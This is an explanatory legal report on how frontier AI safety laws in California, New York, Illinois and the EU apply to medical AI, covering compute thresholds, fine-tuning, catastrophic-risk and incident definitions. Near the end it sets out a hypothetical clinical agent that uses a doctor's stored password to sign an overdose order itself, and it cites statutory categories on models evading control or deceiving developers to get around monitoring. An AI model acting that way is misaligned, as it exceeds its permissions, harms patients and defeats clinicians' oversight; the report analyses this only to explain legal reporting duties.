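# How frontier AI safety laws apply to medical AI: diagnosis, treatment planning and drug discovery

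## Who builds, sells and uses medical AI, and the two kinds of law that apply

Frontier AI safety laws put duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the European Union's AI Act has a chapter that serves a similar purpose. Legislators wrote the state laws to address catastrophic risks such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Much older laws govern medical devices, drugs, hospitals and the people licensed to treat patients. Both kinds of law now matter for medical AI because hospitals, device makers and drug companies have begun to build on the general models that the frontier laws cover.

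The frontier laws bind the developer of the model and affect medicine mostly indirectly. A hospital that only uses another company's model has no duties under them, and neither does a software company that builds a medical product on one. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, interprets the New York statute as excluding every company that only uses, licenses or hosts other developers' models or builds applications on them. Companies that retrain a model on a very large scale may be an exception. Otherwise the duties of a hospital or device maker come from health law and from general rules on privacy and AI use, and most of these apply regardless of the underlying model's size.

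### From the model to the patient

A model developer trains a general model. An application developer turns it into a medical product, such as software that summarises a patient's record or proposes a dose. A healthcare organisation (a hospital, clinic or health system, which EU law calls a deployer) buys the product, connects it to its records and decides which staff may use it. A clinician then reads the output and decides what to do for the patient, though some products now interact with patients directly.

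The developer knows how it trained the model but may know nothing about the ward where a doctor will use it, while the hospital knows its patients but cannot examine how the model works internally. Many legal duties in this field in effect require one party in the chain to write down what the next one needs to know.

The chain starts with a foundation model. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A language model that can draft a contract, debug a program and discuss a rash fits that definition, but a network that only grades photographs of the retina does not.

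Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would have to run continuously for about four months to reach it. Few organisations can pay for that. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by a Washington think tank, cites the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 tracked three models above the threshold and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Those are outside estimates, and later releases have probably raised the count.

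Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular use on a smaller dataset, such as several thousand treatment records from cancer clinics. It changes the model's weights, usually with a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training.

### Ways to build on a general model

The simplest arrangement has no application developer. A doctor types a clinical question into a general chatbot, sometimes under an institutional licence bought by the hospital. The chatbot may not have been designed or tested for that question.

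More often, a company writes software that sends requests to the model through an API (an interface between programs), while the model runs on its developer's servers. The application developer adds instructions, supplies the relevant parts of the patient's record and builds the screen that the clinician sees, but does not change the model's weights. This approach is cheap and quick, but it makes the application developer dependent on a model that another company can change.

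An application developer that fine-tunes a model changes the model itself, so the supplier's test results may no longer describe it. A company can fine-tune a model whose weights it has downloaded, or use a service that the model's developer runs.

In another design, the application developer adds fixed rules around the language model so that it never makes the most important decision. The clearest example so far is UpDoc, an app that diabetes patients talk to by voice or text about their insulin. A locked, deterministic algorithm calculates the dose and the language model handles the conversation, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the app in the same product category as drug dose calculators. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the clearance to 23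 December 2025, six months before the app's developer announced it. The patient's own clinician sets the limits by defining the protocols that treatment plans follow, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM*.

A fixed formula appeals to regulators because the same inputs always give the same dose, so a reviewer can check the arithmetic without first working out how a language model behaves. Some risk remains. If the language model in such a product misrecords a blood-sugar reading, the formula will calculate the dose from the wrong number.

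Real products mix these methods, and a device may contain the manufacturer's own model on top of another developer's foundation model. The FDA treated the two layers separately in a discussion paper of August 2026. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the agency raised the possibility of monitoring both models for drifting performance and invented facts.

### Law that follows the model and law that follows the use

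Frontier laws are model-based, meaning that their duties depend on the resources used to train a model, regardless of how anyone later uses it. Health law is mostly use-based, so its duties depend on the purpose for which someone sells or uses a product. A small program that reads heart tracings can be a medical device, but it is too small for frontier laws to cover. Those laws do cover a giant chatbot, which is not a medical device if its developer does not offer it for medical purposes. If someone builds the giant model into a product that plans treatment, both kinds of law apply, typically to different companies.

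California's legislature explained in the findings of SB 53 why it regulates AI models by size. It wanted to track the most advanced models and alert the public to serious risks from them, while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It also conceded that smaller or less advanced models may one day pose catastrophic risks, which might call for further legislation. The legislature therefore knew that size was only a proxy for risk. Size would be a poor proxy for medical danger, because the harm a wrong diagnosis does has little to do with how many operations went into training the model.

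The focus on developers also set SB 53 apart from what most state legislators had been trying. In October 2025 MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, contrasted it with laws aimed at deployers, the businesses that use AI tools on customers. The firm counted only a dozen AI safety bills that year, compared with 33 broad consumer-protection bills like the one Colorado enacted in 2024. California's earlier and stricter frontier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have bound more parties. Its duties extended to operators of computing clusters and to auditors, according to CSIS, but again not to hospitals.

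The state laws mainly require disclosure. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must report certain serious incidents to a state agency.

Frontier AI safety laws can affect medicine indirectly. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Illinois’ AI Safety Measures Act reflects the growing patchwork* (2026), written by health lawyers, suggests that developers' disclosures and audits may help healthcare organisations to assess, buy and monitor tools that contain frontier models. That seems right within limits. Before signing a contract, a hospital could learn from a transparency report that the developer restricts clinical use, but it probably would not learn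 how often the model misses a tumour. The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, covers the developer's compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, not the model's clinical accuracy.

Complying with a frontier law does not exempt anyone from health law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds its duties to those under any other law and leaves existing rights and remedies unchanged.

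US device law is the purest example of the use-based approach, because it depends on what the maker intends the product to do. One idea in the FDA's discussion paper would let a model's developer submit a file about the model to the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a file would not authorise the model for any device use, and that the device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the paper is not even draft guidance and proposes no change of policy.

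The EU's AI Act combines both approaches. Its chapter on general-purpose models is model-based, and the heaviest duties start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of models that reach this threshold must notify the European Commission and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Other chapters are use-based and class many AI medical devices as high-risk. These rules apply in addition to device law. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that the AI Act applies to such products together with the EU's product-safety legislation. Under the same recital, the Commission may reduce requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

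### A hospital, a software company and a drug company

A hospital's doctors might use a general model to help with diagnosis, entering symptoms, history and test results and getting back a list of conditions to consider. Because the hospital did not train the model, the frontier-law duties fall on the developer, while the hospital must follow the rules on care, privacy and professional practice. McGuireWoods, a law firm, wrote in 2026 that organisations deploying clinical AI must deal with several issues, including HIPAA (the federal health-privacy law), human review of outputs, state rules on who may practise medicine, and monitoring of the tool's safety.

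A software company might fine-tune an existing model on past cases and clinical guidelines, then sell a product that proposes treatment plans. This makes it an application developer and quite possibly the maker of a medical device. Because it has altered the weights, it may also have become a model developer. The state laws count computing for fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold, so whether the company reaches it depends largely on whether the original developer's computing is counted along with its own.

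The drug company uses AI to propose molecules that might bind to a target in the body, and chemists make and test the promising ones. No clinician acts on the output and no patient sees it, so device law mostly does not apply. Drug law applies later, to the molecule. The company might use a general frontier model or a specialised model trained on proteins and compounds, though the specialised model may not count as a foundation model. The work still raises one concern covered by the frontier laws, because knowledge of how to design a medicine overlaps with knowledge of how to design a poison.

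One company can hold several of these roles at once. OpenAI trains frontier models, and on 7 January 2026 it unveiled its own health product, ChatGPT Health, which makes it both model developer and application developer for that product. McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, observed that professional use of the product could bring the company under FDA oversight. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model and offers the result to neighbouring clinics also becomes an application developer. Because the duties depend on the role, an organisation has to work out its role for each product.

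### The main laws and their dates

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that those two laws have the same scope apart from a few qualifiers in New York's, such as a required link to the state. The effective dates vary more. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists when each duty begins. For Europe, the dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the Omnibus into account. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products by a year, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, names medical devices among the products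 affected.

| Law | Party it binds | Trigger | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | More than 10^26 operations of training compute; "large" means revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same compute and revenue thresholds | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
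| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Basic duties for general-purpose models; systemic-risk duties above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Mainly product makers, with some duties for deployers | AI in a product under EU safety law, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| US device law | Device makers | Intended medical purpose | Already in force |
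| State laws on AI in care | Hospitals, clinicians or vendors, depending on the state | Use of AI in care | Varies by state |

Because the laws take effect in stages, a French hospital that buys an AI device in 2027 may get a model whose developer already answers to the Commission, inside a device that the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet cover. Until those duties begin in August 2028, the EU's existing device rules govern the device. An American hospital will notice little on 1 January 2027, when a handful of developers start sending the new filings to agencies in New York and Illinois.

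## Working out whether an organisation counts as a frontier developer

The three state laws impose duties only on frontier developers, and the heaviest duties only on large ones. The definitions come from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which New York and Illinois copied with small changes. A hospital or vendor has to establish whether the model is a foundation model, whether its training used more than 10^26 operations, who did the training, how much revenue the organisation and its affiliates have, and whether the model has a connection with the state. For nearly every organisation in medicine, the answer depends on compute. The main uncertainty is whether an organisation that fine-tunes another company's frontier model counts as a frontier developer.

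### The definitions

A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and many possible uses, so a network that only flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays falls outside the laws, however much computing power its training used. But a medical model trained on a wide mix of text, images and records could meet the definition if it can write reports, answer questions and assign billing codes, even if the company sells it only to hospitals.

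A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, used the same figure to trigger federal reporting. Computing used to run a trained model does not count towards the threshold, even if a hospital runs the model on every admission. Writing instructions for the model or giving it clinical guidelines to consult does not count either, since neither changes the weights. The statutes also count "other material modifications" but do not define the phrase.

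A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. SB 53 adds that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a company can be covered from the first day of a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The New York and Illinois laws define "person" with a list of bodies that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization", which probably excludes a hospital that a county or state runs directly. SB 53's chapter on frontier models doesn't define "person".

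A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any business counts, including patient fees and drug sales. Large health systems and drug companies take in billions of dollars a year, so they exceed the threshold, and a start-up that a drug company controls may too. But an organisation that is not a frontier developer cannot be a large one, whatever its revenue. Affiliates matter only for the revenue figure, so a drug-design company does not become a frontier developer because a sister company trained a frontier model.

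For a widely used model, the connection with the state is rarely in doubt. New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's has no express limit of this kind, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state. The Illinois General Assembly included similar in-state wording in the duty to file a disclosure statement. A model used on a hospital ward in Buffalo is operating in New York wherever its developer is, but using the model does not make the hospital its developer.

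### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb in machine learning puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads):

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Reading the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those go into the formula. Each pass over the data counts, so training on the same records three times triples the total.

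Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, roughly 200,000 patient records of 10,000 tokens each. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.0012% of the 10^26 threshold. The ten thousand chips that would take four months to reach the threshold would finish this job in two minutes. One server with eight such chips would take a little under two days.

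| Training job | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one clinic's records | 8 billion | 200 million | 9.6 × 10^18 | 0.00001% |
| The hospital's fine-tuning job | 100 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.0012% |
| Very large model, ten times the data | 1 trillion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.12% |
| Reaching the threshold by fine-tuning alone | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | About 100% |

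The formula is rough, and it understates the computing used in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and training rewards the good ones, because generating the answers also takes computing. But even a hundredfold error would not change the result for the hospital. An organisation's own fine-tuning on any plausible collection of medical records would not exceed 10^26 operations.

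### Fine-tuning a model that is already above the threshold

This arithmetic is enough only if just the hospital's own computing counts. Suppose the model the hospital fine-tunes took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Under SB 53, the total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The fine-tuned version is therefore probably a frontier model too. It is unclear whether the hospital has "trained" it in the sense that makes the hospital a frontier developer.

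On a literal reading of SB 53, a hospital that fine-tunes a foundation model has trained a frontier model if the total computing used exceeds 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, and the statute counts its computing along with that of the original run. A frontier developer must have used enough computing to meet the statute's technical specifications, but those specifications include the original run. The phrase "a preceding foundation model" is not limited to the developer's own earlier models, and SB 53 directs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

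On a purposive reading, the cumulative rule exists to stop a company from splitting one large training effort into stages and counting each stage separately. That aim does not require a hospital to count another company's computing as its own. This reading also has support in the text. The words "the person has used" point to one person's computing, and this hospital used six millionths of the total. "The developer applies" likewise suggests a single developer that trains a model and then keeps working on it.

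The legislature's stated purposes also support this reading. Its findings refer to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Another provision directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the term "frontier developer" for those "who are themselves at the frontier". A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill's targets as developers who harness "an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the definitions as a way to reach a select set of developers.

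SB 1047, the earlier California bill that was vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, or about 50 trillion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter model. SB 53 has no such threshold, probably because its drafters no longer meant to cover fine-tuners at all. The omission could also mean that any amount of fine-tuning is now enough, but that would make SB 53 far broader than SB 1047 for fine-tuners, and the Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor".

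The literal reading also produces odd results. If a developer trained a model with just under 10^26 operations and a clinic's fine-tuning pushed the total over that threshold, the clinic would be the model's only frontier developer, although it did almost none of the training. It would be responsible for the catastrophic risks of a system it did not build and cannot fully examine.

The purposive reading therefore seems better in California and New York, whose laws share the words "the person has used". It is a little less secure in Illinois, where the definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". That phrase can still mean the trainer's own computing, but it is easier to read as the model's total computing.

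Law firms have been cautious about how fine-tuning counts towards the threshold. Davis Polk notes that the New York threshold includes later training or fine-tuning of an earlier foundation model. The firm does not settle whose computing counts. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to assess whether doing so makes them subject to the law. It also warns that such work could push a model over the threshold even if the original training run did not.

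Officials in both states have ways to clear this up. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions. It must consider how easily a person can tell before training whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The wording won't change until the legislature acts. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt binding rules to implement the law. EU guidance already has a numerical threshold for companies that modify a model, which is a third of the original training compute.

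Until an official answer arrives, a fine-tuner first needs to find out how much computing went into the original model. The transparency report that SB 53 requires need not give the figure, but publishing one under the statute suggests that the developer considers its model a frontier model. New York's office must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will identify many of the likely suppliers but not which models are above the threshold. The surest course is to ask the supplier in writing and to record the fine-tuning job's parameters and tokens.

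If a court did adopt the literal reading, the consequences would depend on the organisation's size. A small software company would have to publish a transparency report when it released its model and report critical safety incidents, but state attorneys general can seek the laws' civil penalties only against large frontier developers. A health system or drug company with revenue above $500 million would face those penalties and the duties reserved for large developers, even if its size had nothing to do with AI.

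A fine-tuner might also argue that its product is no longer a foundation model because it is designed for one task. This argument is more convincing for a model that can output only a structured treatment plan than for one that will still draft a letter or debug a program. But someone could adapt even the more restricted model's weights to other tasks, so it is safer to treat this as a supporting argument.

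### How New York rewrote its definitions

New York adopted the same definitions after amending its RAISE Act, and the change matters for hospitals. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the act in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes. Lawmakers introduced those changes in January 2026, and she signed them on 27 March. In a memorandum with her first signature, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul complained that the bill put broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity".

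Under New York's original law, a frontier model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. A "large developer" had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A health system with $10 billion in revenue and a modest fine-tuning budget would not have counted as a large developer, whatever "trained" meant. The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removed both cost tests and added California's revenue test. Hospitals lost an unintended safeguard, and their position now depends on the compute test and on how courts or regulators read the word "trained".

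The amendment also removed a clause on knowledge distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. A hospital that wants a model on its own servers might have a frontier model answer 100,000 clinical questions, then train a small model to imitate the answers. Under the original law, the small model could count as a frontier model if it had similar or equivalent capabilities and its computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*. Now a distilled model has to pass 10^26 operations, like any other model. The larger model's training does not seem to count towards that total, because the small model is not a modified version of the large one.

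Under the literal reading, a hospital that fine-tuned a frontier model for two days would be a frontier developer, while one that copied much of the same model's ability into a new model would not. New York's legislators deliberately removed a clause that covered derived models, so it would be surprising if they had meant the definition they adopted instead to cover far smaller fine-tuning jobs.

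### Universities and academic medical centres

New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. Cooley notes that California has no comparable exemption, and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly had none either. Illinois does have a narrower provision for researchers, under which making a model available to a third party primarily for research does not count as deploying it.

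An academic medical centre can rely on the New York exemption only in part. The exemption covers the university, but many teaching hospitals are separate legal bodies, and the text does not mention hospitals. It also depends on the activity. Fine-tuning a model to study how well it detects sepsis looks like academic research on an AI model, but using the same model to treat patients is clinical care rather than research, and selling it to other hospitals is commerce. The exemption does not cover a medical school outside New York that supplies a model to a New York hospital.

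Few universities will need the exemption, since hardly any could pay for 10^26 operations. It mainly protects them if the literal reading prevails. A supporter of that reading could ask why legislators would exempt universities that could never reach the threshold on their own. The mention of Empire AI suggests legislators may have wanted to protect shared academic computing as it grew.

### The test applied to the three organisations

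The hospital that uses a general model for diagnosis has not trained a model, so it is not a frontier developer, however large its revenue. The New York law's penalty for lacking a current disclosure statement does not reach the hospital either, because it applies when a disclosure that the section requires is missing, and the section requires disclosures only from large frontier developers. The wording of the penalty could suggest otherwise. It allows $1,000 a day when "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current statement. The law never defines a large frontier model, and a hospital might be said to operate one. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill has the same unclear wording, and its disclosure requirement is limited in the same way.

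The company that fine-tunes a model for treatment planning faces more or less legal doubt depending on which model it chooses. If the original took 5 × 10^25 operations, the company can add its own computing and still be far below the threshold on either reading. If the original took more than 10^26, the company is probably not a frontier developer, but it should record its reasons for thinking so. Using a hosted fine-tuning service complicates the question, because the laws cover anyone who "initiated" the training of a frontier model. The model's developer runs the computers, but the customer supplies the data and starts the job. The customer can still argue that it neither used nor intended to use 10^26 operations. Even if it were a frontier developer, a start-up would avoid the rules for large developers unless a parent company's revenue took it over $500 million.

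The drug company easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but if it only uses another developer's model, it is in the same position as the hospital. Its own molecular model may be too narrow to count as a foundation model, and current biological models generally fall far below the computing threshold. If the company fine-tunes a frontier language model on its chemistry data, it faces the same dispute as the treatment-planning company, but it risks the penalties for large developers. It would clearly be covered only if it trained its own general model with more than 10^26 operations. It would then have to register in New York by 1 January 2027, through a portal the state opened on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

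## Which harms the state frontier laws cover, and whether patient injury is one

The three state laws require frontier developers to manage and report a short list of extreme harms, and most injuries to patients are not on it. Harm from a model that misses tumours or miscalculates doses normally falls outside the laws, even if many people die. The laws can cover injury to a single patient in two situations: when someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and when people lose control of the model.

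### What a covered developer must do

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that addresses ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the danger, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages models that only its own staff use. The developer must follow the framework, review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. New York's requirement is slightly stricter, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the company "approaches" it.

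Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. The report also gives the release date, the model's languages and types of output, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that the big AI companies already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why.

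Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer that falsely told hospitals its model never miscalculates a dose would not break either rule, though it might break consumer-protection law.

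Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state agency, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The agencies will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, so a hospital is unlikely to learn from the summaries which model failed.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's act has no whistleblower section. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed eligibility. The California and Illinois provisions don't protect a hospital nurse who reports a dangerous tool or a developer's employee who only tests medical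 accuracy, so both would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

### The Illinois audit

Of the three state frontier laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

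The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must follow its own framework, so the audit should test whether it has. Incident reporting is in a different section of the act, which the auditor doesn't check, so a developer could pass its audit despite having failed to report an incident.

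It is uncertain who will do this work. The law firm Akerman, which analysed the bill before the governor signed it, found no broadly recognised certification standards or licensing for AI safety auditors. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, pointed to a growing field that includes large accounting firms. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of California's SB 53 also required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them to address opponents' concerns.

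### Who enforces the laws, and whether a patient can sue

The attorney general in each state enforces that state's law. A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. In Illinois, skipping the audit is also a violation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
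|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, and employees can sue | No | Yes, but the act creates no right to sue |
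| Patient's right to sue under the law | None provided | Expressly none | Expressly none |

A patient cannot sue a developer for breaking the state frontier laws. New York and Illinois expressly rule this out. SB 53 does not address it, but the only remedy it provides for a breach of the developer's safety duties is a civil penalty, which only the attorney general can seek. Patients can still sue under other law, and a court might consider a breach as evidence in an ordinary injury case. The New York State Senate's text preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. After a medical injury, a developer could use that argument to blame the hospital or the company that built the product.

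The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's original act would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by working on, using or releasing a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size and kind. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and it must happen in one of a few listed ways. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

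The harm must also arise from a "single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or that, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades the control of its developer or user.

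An event must meet both the size and the route requirements to count as a catastrophic risk. Some summaries obscure this, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, which presents the 50-person threshold and the routes as alternatives in one bulleted list. That would make any event with 50 deaths a catastrophic risk, and the statutory text does not support that reading. The difference is large for medicine because a medical disaster could easily reach the threshold without following any of the routes.

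There are three exclusions. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which might include some care in federal hospitals. The third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Medical products nearly always combine a model with other software, so a developer could invoke this exclusion when the fault lay in, for example, the hospital's records system.

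### The definition of a critical safety incident

Catastrophic risk determines what developers must assess in advance, while the definition of a critical safety incident determines what they must report afterwards. It has four categories, again identical in the three states:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
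- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The reporting categories for model weights and loss of control set no minimum number of casualties, and the injury need not be serious. A developer may therefore have to report an event far too small to be a catastrophe.

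### A faulty update that gives wrong doses

Suppose many hospitals use a vendor's product, built on a frontier model, to propose drug doses. The model's developer releases an update that sometimes misplaces a decimal point, and more than 50 patients die before anyone traces the cause.

The number of deaths is high enough, and the model clearly contributed to them, but they did not happen in any of the ways listed. Nobody made a weapon, and the model did not evade anyone's control but performed its assigned task badly. The deaths would therefore not be covered even if they arose from a single incident. Whether they did is open to argument, since deaths in forty hospitals over two weeks could be one event with one cause or forty separate events. Akerman lists "single incident" among the terms the Illinois law leaves undefined.

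The remaining route is the list of serious crimes, which includes murder and assault but not manslaughter or criminal negligence. A pharmacist who killed patients by misreading a decimal point might be charged with manslaughter, but murder generally requires an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for human life. If the comparison considered only what a model did, on the grounds that a model has no intentions, almost any fatal mistake would be murder, and there would have been little reason to list particular crimes. The argument for murder would be stronger if there were records of the model identifying the doses as lethal and ordering them anyway.

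Human oversight is another obstacle. If a pharmacist checks each dose, the model is acting with meaningful oversight. If staff approve hundreds of doses an hour without reading them, a lawyer could argue that the oversight was not meaningful, but the event would still not involve any of the listed crimes.

The faulty update is therefore probably not a catastrophic risk under these laws, and the developer need not report the deaths as harm from one. The loss-of-control category does not fit well either, because the developer could withdraw the update at any time. If the update substantially modified the model, the developer had to publish a new transparency report, but the law did not require it to test doses first.

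If an intruder or employee altered the weights without the developer's permission, however, the developer would have to report the event after an injury to just one patient. A careless update that the developer had authorised would remain outside the laws' scope even if it caused 51 deaths. This distinction makes some sense in laws about the security of powerful models, but it would be a strange way to protect patients.

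### A clinical agent that escapes its limits

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that runs on a frontier model. An agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, and this one drafts medication orders for a doctor to sign. It finds a doctor's stored password and signs an order itself. The order gives one patient an overdose, which causes a seizure.

This event is probably reportable, because the definition includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" with no minimum number of victims. Harm from a catastrophic risk already has its own category, so a separate category for loss of control would add almost nothing if it had the same 50-person threshold. Unlike the deception category, the loss-of-control category also doesn't refer expressly to catastrophic risk. A developer might still argue that the threshold applies, since the legislature's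 findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 mention loss of control as a source of catastrophic risk.

It is harder to say what counts as losing control, because the laws do not define it. An agent that gets around a signature requirement is a fairly convincing example, while one that orders the wrong drug within its permissions has made an ordinary error. An agent that signs orders because the hospital's IT department mistakenly gave it too much access falls between the two. It is also unclear whose control matters. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to the control of the "developer or user", and the user could naturally be the hospital, but the incident definition does not specify whose control must be lost. The developer could argue that it never lost control because it could have cut off the hospital's access at any moment. That argument seems weak if the patient had already received an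 overdose, but no court has decided the question.

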